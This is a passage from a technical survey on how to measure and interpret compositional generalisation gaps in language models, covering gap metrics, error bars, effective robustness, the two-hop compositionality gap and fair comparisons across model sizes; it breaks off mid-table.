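A researcher who reported only one measure of the gap could use the same CFQ results to conclude either that better exemplars help the model generalise or that they make the problem worse. In both cases, readers wouldn't learn that the model still got almost four in five compositional questions wrong. A report should always give the in-distribution and compositional accuracies alongside whichever measure of the gap it uses.

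### Floors and ceilings

Accuracy lies between 0% and 100%, which limits how large a gap can be. Suppose that new combinations lower the log-odds of a correct answer by exactly 2 for every model. The other two gaps then depend entirely on each model's in-distribution accuracy.

| ID accuracy | Compositional accuracy | Absolute gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 8.5 | 85% |
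| 50% | 11.9% | 38.1 | 76% |
| 73% | 26.8% | 46.2 | 63% |
| 90% | 54.9% | 35.1 | 39% |
| 99% | 93.1% | 5.9 | 6% |

The absolute gap is small for both the weakest model, which has little accuracy to lose, and the strongest. The relative gap falls with each row of the table. We should therefore expect the relative gap to shrink for almost any model that gets better at the task, even if new combinations remain just as much of an obstacle.

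Some real models score 0% on the compositional test, which pushes both the absolute and the relative gap to their limits. Qiu and colleagues also adapted T5 by prompt tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains only a short string of numbers placed before each question. With eight cross-domain examples in the SMCalFlow-CS training set, the smallest T5 scored 9.4% on the ID test and the largest scored 83.1%, but both scored 0% on the cross-domain test. The relative gap is 100% for both models, and the absolute gap is about nine times as large for the bigger one, even though their compositional scores are the same.

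At the other extreme, every T5 model they fine-tuned on COGS scored 100% on the ID test, so the gap equals the compositional error rate. The highest achievable score can also be below 100% if some reference answers are wrong or ambiguous. From a small sample of questions that every model failed, they estimated that such faults, together with output symbols missing from training, accounted for about 70% of the ID errors on SMCalFlow-CS but only 10% of the cross-domain errors. Faults like these lower the ID score more than the compositional score, so they make the gap look smaller.

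The choice between absolute and relative gaps can reverse a ranking. Sun and colleagues trained a one-directional recurrent network on COGS that scored 99.3% on the ID test and 21.3% on the generalisation set. Neural-BTG, a network with a built-in parser intended to help it generalise compositionally, scored 68.8% and 2.8%. Neural-BTG has the smaller absolute gap (66 points against 78) but the larger relative gap (96% against 79%). The relative gap gives the more sensible order here, since Neural-BTG was worse on both tests.

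But the relative gap is unreliable when ID accuracy is close to zero. If a model gets four of 200 ID questions right and two of 200 compositional questions, its relative gap is 50%. With three correct compositional answers the gap would be 25%, and with five it would be −25%. For this reason, Hosseini and colleagues left several models with almost zero accuracy out of their analysis of SCAN and CFQ.

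They also plotted the relative gap against compositional accuracy, which helps readers avoid misreading it. On SCAN, two versions of Codex had similar relative gaps, but one averaged 16% accuracy in the compositional conditions and the other 2%. If their relative gaps were equal, the better model's absolute gap would be eight times as large.

The log-odds gap has the opposite weakness, because it is infinite if either accuracy is exactly 0% or 100%. To avoid this, statisticians often add 0.5 to both the number of right answers and the number of wrong answers. The result then depends on the number of questions, so a perfect score becomes log-odds of 6.0 with 200 questions and 7.6 with 1,000.

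### The margin of error

Test questions are a sample of the questions the designers could have asked, and a different sample would have given a slightly different gap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar questions. If a model gets a fraction p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

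and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. When two scores come from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors.

Take a model that gets 80% of 1,000 ID questions and 70% of 200 compositional questions right:

SE(ID) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000) ≈ 0.0126

SE(OOD) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.0324

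SE(gap) = √(0.0126² + 0.0324²) ≈ 0.0348

The margin of error is 1.96 × 3.48 ≈ 6.8 points, so the gap is 10 ± 6.8 points and could plausibly be anything from 3 to 17. Most of the uncertainty comes from the compositional test, which is smaller. Increasing it to 1,000 questions would reduce the margin to 3.8 points, while increasing the ID test to 5,000 would only reduce it to 6.4.

The relative gap is 10/80, or 12.5%. Its interval is easiest to calculate from the ratio OOD/ID, which is 0.875. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

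√((0.0324 / 0.7)² + (0.0126 / 0.8)²) ≈ 0.049

so the ratio lies between 0.875 × e<sup>−0.096</sup> ≈ 0.80 and 0.875 × e<sup>0.096</sup> ≈ 0.96. The relative gap therefore has a 95% interval of about 4% to 20%. The log-odds gap is 0.54, with an interval of 0.20 to 0.88.

The bootstrap gives similar intervals without a separate formula for each measure. A program randomly draws 1,000 questions from the ID results and 200 from the compositional results, putting each one back before the next draw. It calculates the gap from these and repeats the process thousands of times (Hosseini and colleagues used 5,000 repetitions). The middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, but it is convenient for ratios.

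The bootstrap fails when a model gets everything wrong, because every resample also scores 0% and the interval has no width. An exact binomial interval for 0 correct answers out of 200 runs from 0% to 1.8%. Small groups of questions give wide intervals with any method. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) report intervals wider than ±25 points for groups of fewer than 15 questions. On COGS, Qiu and colleagues used 50 sentences for each type of generalisation, so a score of 50% on one type has a margin of about ±14 points.

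These formulas also give margins of error for the PaLM results in the table. CFQ has 1,000 questions in each set and three MCD splits. The better exemplars raised the absolute gap by 6.1 points, with a margin of about ±4.5 points, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the rise. GeoQuery is much smaller, with 280 questions for the standard split and 110 for each of three TMCD splits. The absolute gap there fell by 3.8 points, but the margin is almost ±9 points, so the result is too uncertain to show that the gap shrank.

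### Questions that come in groups

The standard formula assumes that each question is a separate piece of evidence. Compositional tests often break this assumption because many questions share a template or test the same type of combination, so a model that fails one will probably fail the others.

Suppose the 200 compositional questions come from 20 templates with ten questions each. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two questions from the same template, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1)ρ. With a modest correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8 and the estimated gap is 10 ± 10.9 points. If the model gets either all or none of the questions from each template right, the 200 questions give only as much information as 20 independent ones, and the margin is ±20 points.

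Miller found that the correct standard error on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, was three times the one from the simple formula. On a set of maths problems translated into several languages, it was almost twice the simple one. A bootstrap gives the right interval only if it draws whole groups of related questions instead of single questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this.

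Such mistakes may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of the example, the real margin would be between ±11 and ±17 points, and a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a group. T5-Base's average of 83.3% on COGS combines roughly 96% on the 18 lexical types with 5% on the three structural ones. For a claim about more sentences of the same 21 types, we can treat the 21,000 sentences as independent, which gives a margin of ±0.5 points. A claim about compositional generalisation in English has to treat the 21 types as a sample of all the ways to recombine English, which widens the margin to about ±15 points. Even that is optimistic, because Kim and Linzen did not choose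 the types at random.

### Runs and splits

Even a score with no measurement error may describe only one training run. When Sun and colleagues trained BART with different random seeds, its accuracy on SCAN's random split averaged 99.1%, with a spread of about one point. On the "turn left" split, it averaged 63.1%, with a spread of 19 points. The gap can therefore vary between runs even when ID scores are high and stable.

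They also compared the ranking of models on a split with the ranking from a second set of runs, and found an average agreement of 0.76, where 1 means the same order every time. Some differences between models in this field would probably disappear if someone repeated the experiment.

To include this variation, divide the variance between runs by the number of runs and add it to the variance from the questions. With five runs and a standard deviation of seven points, which is typical of Kim and Linzen's networks, the example becomes

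√(3.48² + 7² / 5) ≈ 4.7 points

and the margin grows from ±6.8 to ±9.2 points. Strictly, it should be a little larger still, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Qiu and colleagues ran each split once because of the cost, so readers cannot make this correction for their results.

With in-context learning there is no training run to repeat, but a model may give different answers to the same prompt. Miller recommends asking each question several times, averaging its scores, and then calculating the standard error across questions. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking each one twice reduces the variance of the overall score by a third, but no number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds. He advises against making the model less random just to steady the score, since this changes the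 model's behaviour and can make the score less precise. Counting ten answers to one question as ten separate questions makes the standard error too small.

The choice of split can affect the measured gap more than the choice of test questions or random seed. In Qiu and colleagues' study, a fine-tuned T5-Base scored 99.6% on CFQ's random split and 61.1%, 19.2% and 15.1% on the three MCD splits. The gaps are 38.5, 80.4 and 84.5 points, each with a margin of error of about three points or less. Their average, 67.8 points, differs from each of them by more than 12 points. On SMCalFlow-CS, the same model's gap was 61 points with eight cross-domain training examples and 24 points with 32.

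### Paired items

If the same questions appear in both conditions, the margin can be much smaller. The crossed design allows this because an experimenter can ask each question with both same-side and opposite-side exemplars. The table shows invented results for 200 questions.

| | Right with opposite-side exemplars | Wrong with opposite-side exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Right with same-side exemplars | 135 | 25 |
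| Wrong with same-side exemplars | 5 | 35 |

In-distribution accuracy is 160/200, or 80%, and compositional accuracy is 140/200, or 70%. The 10-point gap comes entirely from the 30 questions whose results differ between the two conditions. Each question scores 1 if the model got it right only with same-side exemplars, −1 if only with opposite-side exemplars, and 0 otherwise. The scores have a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 30/200 − 0.10² = 0.14, so the standard error is √(0.14/200) ≈ 0.026 and the 95% confidence interval is 10 ± 5.2 points. Treating the two conditions as separate sets of questions would give ±8.4 points.

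Pairing also reduces the uncertainty when comparing two models' gaps, even if the ID and compositional questions are different, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. The method subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question, then averages these differences separately for each test. The difference between the two averages is the difference between the models' gaps, and its variance is the sum of the averages' variances. This requires per-question results, which few papers publish.

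*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models. Six models make 15 pairs. If all six were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce a false difference in about one comparison in 20. *evalci* corrects for this across all the pairs, including those a researcher might not have planned to report.

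### The accuracy to expect

None of the three formulas shows whether a gap is large for a model with a given ID accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) illustrate this problem in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* by comparing two image classifiers. The first classifier's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a test with different images, while the second's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new images, but its gap is almost three times as large.

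Their solution is to estimate the accuracy that an ordinary model with the same standard score would have on the new test. They plotted the two accuracies of 78 ordinary classifiers, converted to log-odds, and drew the line that fitted best. On a new version of the ImageNet test set, the line predicted the second accuracy almost perfectly. A model's effective robustness is its distance above or below the prediction:

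effective robustness = actual OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy expected at the model's ID accuracy

Suppose that the line for some compositional test is logit(OOD) = 0.9 × logit(ID) − 0.6, where logit means log-odds.

| | ID | Compositional | Absolute gap (points) | Expected compositional | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 10 | 65.6% | +4.4 |
| Model B | 95% | 87% | 8 | 88.6% | −1.6 |

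Model B has the smaller gap, but it generalises slightly worse than an ordinary model with the same ID score. Model A generalises better than expected for its ID score, despite its larger gap. The log-odds gap is a simple version of the same comparison that assumes the line has a slope of 1, whereas effective robustness uses a slope fitted to data.

Effective robustness can be positive even when a training method has lowered OOD accuracy. Training classifiers to resist deliberately altered images raised their effective robustness on one video test by 6.7 points on average, but among those built on one common network, accuracy on that test was 8.5 points lower than without this training. They had moved further above the line because they had become less accurate on the standard test. Taori and colleagues therefore also report how much a training method changes OOD accuracy.

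In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller (a different lead author from the earlier Miller), Taori and colleagues found similar lines on many other pairs of image tests. Changing a model's size, training length or amount of training data usually moved it along the line but not off it. But on images of tumour tissue from a new hospital, models with the same 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) describes cases in which models with better ID scores do worse on the out-of-distribution test.

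Pretraining adds another difficulty because some pretrained image models follow a different line from models trained from scratch. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) addresses comparisons between models trained on different data, where a single ID test can mislead. The same problem arises with language models trained on different text. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) measured language models' effective robustness against a line fitted to fully fine-tuned models, but it tested them on other question-answering datasets rather than on new combinations of familiar parts.

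### Expected accuracy on compositional splits

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tried this on compositional splits of images in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and plotted accuracy on held-out combinations against ID accuracy. For example, a model might be trained on photographs of cats and dogs and sketches of cats, then tested on sketches of dogs. At the same ID accuracy, models trained on many styles of image generally had higher held-out accuracy than those trained on few, except on very rough drawings, where all the models failed.

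They also made a more direct comparison, which needs no line. They trained another model with the held-out combinations included and gave it the same test. On sketches it scored 44.3%, against 28.1% for the model that had never seen sketches of those objects. Because the test was the same, harder questions cannot explain this 16-point gap. Researchers could do the same with a language model by adding other examples of the tested combinations to its fine-tuning data while keeping the training set the same size.

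For language models, the closest equivalent seems to be Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues' (2023) *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*. They compared Transformers with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers on COGS and three other tasks. The deeper models did better on the compositional tests, but also in distribution, which might have explained the difference. So they compared the models at the points in fine-tuning where their in-distribution loss was equal, and the deeper models still generalised better. Loss measures how little probability a model gives to the correct answers, and it can keep falling after accuracy has reached 100%.

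This controls for ID performance but does not show what to expect from an ordinary language model. Nobody appears to have published a line fitted to a large set of language models on SCAN, COGS or CFQ. Such a line would be of little use on COGS with the usual training set, because models with almost the same ID accuracy can have very different generalisation scores. Five of the six models that Sun and colleagues tested scored between 99.1% and 99.7% on the ID test, but between 14.8% and 82.9% on the generalisation set.

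GeoQuery looks more promising. Two recurrent networks, a Transformer and T5 scored 74.0%, 78.9%, 82.3% and 92.5% on its standard split and 46.5%, 55.9%, 56.7% and 91.0% on its template split, so their ranking was the same on both. Four models are too few to fit a reliable line, and the expected accuracy would have its own margin of error, which Taori and colleagues estimated by bootstrapping the models. Training each model on differently sized subsets of the training data would add points and spread out the ID scores. This worked for image classifiers but would need checking on compositional splits, where a smaller training set may also remove the variety a model needs to generalise.

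## Separating failure to combine from failure on the parts

A model can score lower on a compositional test simply because the questions have more steps, since errors build up over steps just as they do over the symbols of a long answer. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, regardless of the earlier steps, and any wrong step makes the final answer wrong. It will answer 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 77.4% of five-step questions correctly, but only 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 59.9% of ten-step questions. If the five-step questions are the in-distribution test and the ten-step questions are the compositional test, the absolute gap is 17.5 percentage points. The model still has no special difficulty combining steps, because it is as reliable on the tenth step as on the first.

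### How errors add up

The size of this effect depends on how accurate the single steps are.

| Accuracy per step | Five steps | Ten steps | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 16.8% | 2.8% | 14.0 |
| 87% | 49.8% | 24.8% | 25.0 |
| 95% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 17.5 |
| 99% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 4.7 |

If the compositional questions have twice as many steps as the ID questions, compounding alone reduces an accuracy of x to x². The difference, x − x², is never more than 0.25, or 25 points, so it cannot explain the gap of almost 100 points on SCAN's "jump" split.

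*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate that a model's success rate falls to s after ln(s) / ln(p) steps, where p is its accuracy per step. At 95% accuracy per step, a model can complete 13 steps before its success rate drops below 50%, and at 99% it can complete 68. A small improvement on single steps can therefore greatly reduce a gap on long questions, even if the model has become no better at combining steps.

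### Comparing the score with a prediction

To allow for compounding, an experimenter can measure the model's accuracy on each kind of step separately and multiply the results:

expected accuracy = p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>

If a model's score on the whole task is well below the product of its accuracies on the parts, something other than ordinary errors on the steps is probably making it fail. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) states this product rule in logarithms, so that the log accuracies of independent questions add up. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* that the rule assumes the model is as accurate on each part within the whole task as on that part alone, and that success on one part does not make success on another more or less likely.

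In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) joined 1,200 pairs of school maths problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. They predicted each model's accuracy on the pairs by multiplying its accuracies on the two sets of problems, so a model that solves 90% of each set should solve 81% of the pairs. Most models scored lower than predicted.

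Some models made more mistakes on the first problem when a second one followed it, even though the first did not depend on the second. Models also often failed the second problem after solving the first. When the second problem didn't need the first answer, having both in the prompt lowered accuracy only slightly. This suggests that some of the shortfall came from having to use the first answer in the second problem, which is closer to a failure to combine than to a failure on the parts.

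The predicted accuracy on multi-step questions has its own margin of error, which can be large. Suppose a model gets 95% of 1,000 single steps right, which predicts 59.9% accuracy on ten-step questions. The margin is ±1.4 points on the single-step accuracy but ±8.5 points on the prediction. If the model then gets 52% of 500 ten-step questions right, it falls 7.9 points short, with a margin of ±9.6 points, so the shortfall could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 single steps, the margin on the shortfall would be ±5.1 points, and the same shortfall would be convincing.

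### When independence fails

Real questions vary in difficulty, which makes the prediction too low. Suppose the model gets 99% of the steps right in half the questions and 91% in the other half. The average is still 95%, but accuracy on ten-step questions is (0.99<sup>10</sup> + 0.91<sup>10</sup>) / 2 ≈ 64.7%, compared with a prediction of 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 59.9%. A model that has some trouble combining steps could therefore still match the prediction.

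Steps can also become harder when there are more of them. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models writing tasks with up to 12 simultaneous requirements, such as avoiding a certain letter or using exactly three paragraphs. Failures on different requirements were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067. But models met a given requirement 70.7% of the time when it was the only one and 40.7% when there were eight. They met all eight in 5.7% of tasks.

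The prediction from single requirements, 0.707<sup>8</sup> ≈ 6.2%, is close to the observed score only because two departures from the multiplication rule happen to cancel out. First, models were less accurate on each requirement when given eight at once, and using that lower accuracy gives 0.407<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.08%. Second, the observed score is much higher than 0.08%, probably because the averages combine very different models. GPT-5.5 met 79.8% of all requirements and Kimi K2.6 met 15.5%, so the strongest models account for most of the complete successes. An experimenter should therefore make the comparison separately for each model.

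Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and had them keep a running total, adding one word's number per turn without writing out any reasoning. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The more wrong totals the researchers put in the record of earlier turns, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Versions of the Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem.

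The way experimenters score repeated attempts can also create a shortfall. Liu and colleagues prove that if a question counts as solved when any of several attempts succeeds, the product rule overestimates success on the whole task. Suppose a model solves each of two parts half of the time. With four attempts, it solves each part at least once in 94% of cases, so the rule predicts 88% for the whole. But solving the whole requires getting both parts right in the same attempt, which happens a quarter of the time. The chance of doing so at least once in four attempts is 68%, so the scoring alone creates a 20-point shortfall.

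### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues introduced a measure in 2022 that avoids multiplying averages. They asked two-hop questions, in which the answer to one question is needed for the next, and also asked each step on its own. The compositionality gap counts only the questions whose steps the model answers correctly:

compositionality gap = (steps right, whole question wrong) / (steps right)

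Suppose a model gets both steps right for 600 of 1,000 questions, but answers the full question correctly for only 360 of those 600. The compositionality gap is the share of the 600 that it gets wrong, 240/600, or 40%. The other 400 questions do not count. This measure works even if some questions are harder than others at both steps, because the experimenter checks the steps of each question individually.

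*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) describes the original experiment, which tested the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. According to Vasileva, the gap was about 40% regardless of model size. Those models are now old, but small recent models show the same pattern. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with one to two billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains. The models answered 19 or 20 questions correctly when asked each step separately, but only 11 or 12 when asked the combined questions in their first wording. Compounding the errors from the separate steps would predict at least 19 correct answers. When the models failed, they typically gave the answer to the first step, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

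A model can answer a question correctly once without reliably knowing the fact. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, with errors at random, it will fail 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the two-hop questions whose parts it answered correctly on their own, even if it has no special difficulty combining facts. Yu and colleagues therefore also required models to answer several rewordings of each single-fact question consistently. This removed 15% to 44% of the cases that had passed the usual check and lowered the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points.

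Three models with similarly stable knowledge still had substantially different failure rates on questions that combined two facts (0%, 12% and 47%). The samples contain only 17 to 25 questions each, but the exact 95% confidence intervals for the lowest and highest rates (0–20% and 24–71%) do not overlap.

### Eighteen tasks

Khandelwal and Pavlick extended the measure beyond encyclopedic questions to tasks that each apply one function to an input and a second function to the result.

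| Type of task | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, then translation | 3 | bogus → authentic → auténtico |
| Factual recall | 9 | *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* → John Boyne → 1971 |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 922 → 1022 → 2044 |
| Letters of a word | 1 | responsible → responsibl → lbisnopser |
| Colours | 1 | 8a735a → 598a73 → dimgray |

The prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input, with no instructions, and answers had to match exactly to be scored as correct. For the book task, the examples paired titles with years and did not mention authors. Some tasks allow the functions in either order. For example, a model can translate a word and then find its opposite, or find the opposite first and then translate it. For these tasks, a question counted only if the model could do each step in both orders.

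The three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had a gap of 20% to 100%, depending on the task. Tests on a wider range of models covered four of the tasks, with 100 questions each.

| Models compared | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion → 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion → 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini (a reasoning model) | 49% → 18% |
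| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model) | 41% → 31% |

The reasoning models could use up to 2,000 tokens before answering. OpenAI does not publish enough about o4-mini to show why its gap was so much smaller than GPT-4o's.

Part of the gap in the other models may come from the prompts. A model given only input-output pairs has to infer the task, which is presumably harder for two functions than for one. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as model size increased, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model came much closer to closing it. A gap remained, but the original figures are best read as results for prompts without instructions.

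Including only questions whose steps a model answers correctly also means that each model's gap is measured on a different set of questions. A larger model usually gets more of the steps right, so its gap may include harder questions that are excluded for a smaller one. Reporting the gap on the questions whose steps both models answer correctly would make the comparison fairer.

### Newer figures, with and without reasoning

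All the models in the table have been superseded. Greenblatt tested several newer ones for *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), using questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer without writing out any steps. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and the much older GPT-4 answered 9.7%. For Gemini and Opus, the prompts also included the numbers from 1 to 300, which gave the models more room for computation before the answer. Without the added numbers, Gemini scored 46% and Opus 17%.

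With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 99.7% of the single steps and 96.8% of the questions with two to four steps. The product rule predicts about 99% for the multi-step questions, which leaves about two points unexplained. When it had to answer immediately, the same model did worse than Opus 4, so it got fewer than 31% of the two-hop questions right. If it knows the single steps equally well in both conditions, its compositionality gap is about 3% with reasoning and more than two thirds without it.

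Models do not easily learn to combine facts without writing out the steps. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), this ability began to appear only in the largest training runs, which used models with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text.

Models can still show large gaps on maths problems when they write out their work. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, had a strong model divide each of 354 problems into intermediate steps. They counted a composition failure if a model could solve each step separately but could not solve the full problem, even when given the steps and their answers. Each test allowed eight attempts. Six models failed in this way on 33% to 48% of the problems, or 24% to 37% excluding likely grading errors.

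Supplying the intermediate answers is a strong control, because the model no longer needs to get every step right in one attempt. But Wang and colleagues could not test the last step separately, since its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. Some failures may therefore come from a last step that is hard in itself. They also selected problems that a model had failed in all eight attempts but whose steps it could solve, so the percentages are weak evidence about maths problems in general.

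### Looking for the intermediate answer

A correct answer to a two-hop question does not show that the model computed the intermediate result. It might have learned to map a film directly to its director's year of birth. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate result inside the models using the logit lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, then converts the last layer's output into a score for every word or word piece in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this conversion to the outputs of earlier layers, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there.

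They used the smaller Llama 3 model for most of this work and included only questions whose steps it could answer. When it correctly gave the Spanish for the opposite of a word, the English opposite usually became prominent in the middle layers, before the Spanish word did. But when it correctly gave the year a film's director was born, there was almost never a detectable trace of the director. Even among the arithmetic tasks, the intermediate number was easier to detect in some than in others.

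In most examples, the intermediate result was either prominent or nearly absent. The researchers scored its prominence from 0 to 1, and 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. The model was not much more accurate on tasks where the intermediate result was more prominent (r² = 0.22), so it could evidently reach correct answers with or without a prominent one.

Which of the two the model uses seems to depend on how it represents words. For some tasks, adding the same vector to the representation of any input gives approximately the representation of its answer. The better this worked for a task, the weaker the trace of the intermediate result (r² = 0.65 across tasks).

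The logit lens can miss information stored in another form, so the lack of a trace does not prove that the model skipped the step. A visible trace may also play no part in producing the answer. To test whether the model used the intermediate result, the researchers copied an internal representation from one question into another, for example from a question asking for the opposite of word A in German into one asking for the opposite of word B in Spanish. On the translation tasks, this made the original answer less likely and the Spanish for the opposite of A more likely, which suggests that the model was using the intermediate result. The effects were smaller on the other tasks.

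### Known parts and new combinations

Unlike the gap between ID and compositional accuracy, the compositionality gap leaves out questions whose parts the model gets wrong, but it does not ensure that the combination is new. All ten examples in Khandelwal and Pavlick's prompts combine the same two functions as the question. This makes the test in-distribution by the definition used for in-context learning, even though the question's input does not appear in the examples.

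Pretraining leakage is also possible, since a web page about a book could easily include the year its author was born. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. This removes one shortcut, but the model may still have been trained on the same kind of combination with other names.

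A compositional split has the opposite weakness, because experimenters usually do not check whether the model knows the parts of each question. They can combine the two methods by testing the parts of every question on both sides of the split. In this invented example, the model never answers a question correctly if it gets any part wrong.

| | ID test | Compositional test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | 500 |
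| All parts right | 450 | 350 |
| All parts and whole question right | 400 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Compositionality gap | 11% | 14% |

The absolute gap between the tests is 20 points, but the failure rate on questions whose parts the model knows rises by only three points. Most of the gap therefore comes from parts that the model knows less well.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of control into the training data. The researchers trained a small Transformer from scratch on invented facts. The training set included every fact on its own, but its two-hop questions used only some of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in two-hop training questions, even if the first had not. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance.

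The analysis suggests that the lower layers computed the intermediate result in both cases, but the upper layers had not learned to combine it with a fact that appeared only on its own in training. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reviews evidence that the second step is also the bottleneck in larger models.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit using ordinary English sentences about 100,000 invented people. Some people appeared in two-hop statements during pretraining, such as one about a friend's date of birth, while others appeared only in single facts. In the most successful version, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in the first group who were left out of fine-tuning. For the second group, it correctly answered 82% of single-hop questions but only 1% of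 two-hop questions. If the hops were independent, the product rule would predict about 67%, so gaps in the model's knowledge of single facts explain little of the failure.

These were small models that had to answer without reasoning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned larger ones, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Real facts have probably appeared in many more contexts during pretraining, so a model may recall two facts equally well but be less able to combine one of them with other facts.

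## Comparing models of different sizes

Language models have improved on most tasks as they have grown larger, so researchers have asked whether the compositional gap will also close with size. Size means the number of parameters, the values a network adjusts during training. A fair comparison changes as little as possible besides size, which is difficult because large and small models usually differ in other ways.

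### What to hold fixed

Qiu and colleagues needed models pretrained in the same way at several sizes that outsiders could adapt by more than one method. They chose T5, in five sizes from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, and PaLM, in three sizes from 8 billion to 540 billion. GPT-3 did not qualify because OpenAI had not released its parameters.

T5 and PaLM are families, sets of models that share a design and pretraining data. Models of the same size can have different gaps if they come from different families. *The Mystery of Compositional Generalization in Graph-based Generative Commonsense Reasoning* (Fu and Frank, 2024) compared models with about seven billion parameters each. Every question listed a few concepts, such as "oven", "pizza" and "cheese", with a graph of the relations between them, and the model had to write a sentence that used the concepts. In the in-distribution condition,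 the four exemplars combined the same types of relation as the question. In the compositional condition, they included each type but never that combination. Llama 2 used 71.8% of the listed concepts in the first condition and 67.8% in the second, while Mistral used 69.9% and 59.9%. Mistral's gap was ten points and Llama 2's was four, so comparing a small Llama with a large Mistral could not separate the effect of size from that of family.

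The same problem appears if we put Qiu and colleagues' two model families on one curve. After fine-tuning on SMCalFlow-CS with 32 cross-domain examples, the 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 59.2% on the cross-domain test, and the two smaller PaLM models scored 46.4% (8 billion) and 51.1% (62 billion). The larger of these two PaLM models did better than the smaller one, and T5's accuracy was about the same at 60 million parameters as at 11 billion, but comparing the 11-billion T5 with the 62-billion PaLM would suggest that size hurts accuracy.

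The models also have to be compared using the same split, task training data, notation, scoring rule and number of exemplars. When Hosseini and colleagues increased the number of exemplars from one to ten, Codex's relative gap shrank on CFQ and GeoQuery but grew on SCAN.

Some settings, such as the learning rate, are harder to match fairly. To save computing time, Qiu and colleagues chose learning rates using only the smaller models and then applied them to the larger ones. They note that tuning each size separately might have raised the scores. If the best learning rate depends on size, reusing rates chosen for smaller models puts the larger ones at a disadvantage. Giving each size the same amount of tuning would be fairer.

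Networks with the same parameter count can also differ in shape. Petty and colleagues found that deeper Transformers generalised better than shallower ones of the same size. Researchers should therefore report whether their larger models are also deeper.

### Fine-tuning T5 and PaLM

The table shows Qiu and colleagues' compositional accuracies after fine-tuning, averaged where a dataset has several splits of the same kind. Their COGS scores are higher than those in earlier sections partly because they used a simpler notation without variables.

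| Model | COGS | CFQ, MCD | GeoQuery, template | GeoQuery, TMCD | GeoQuery, length | SMCalFlow-CS, cross-domain |
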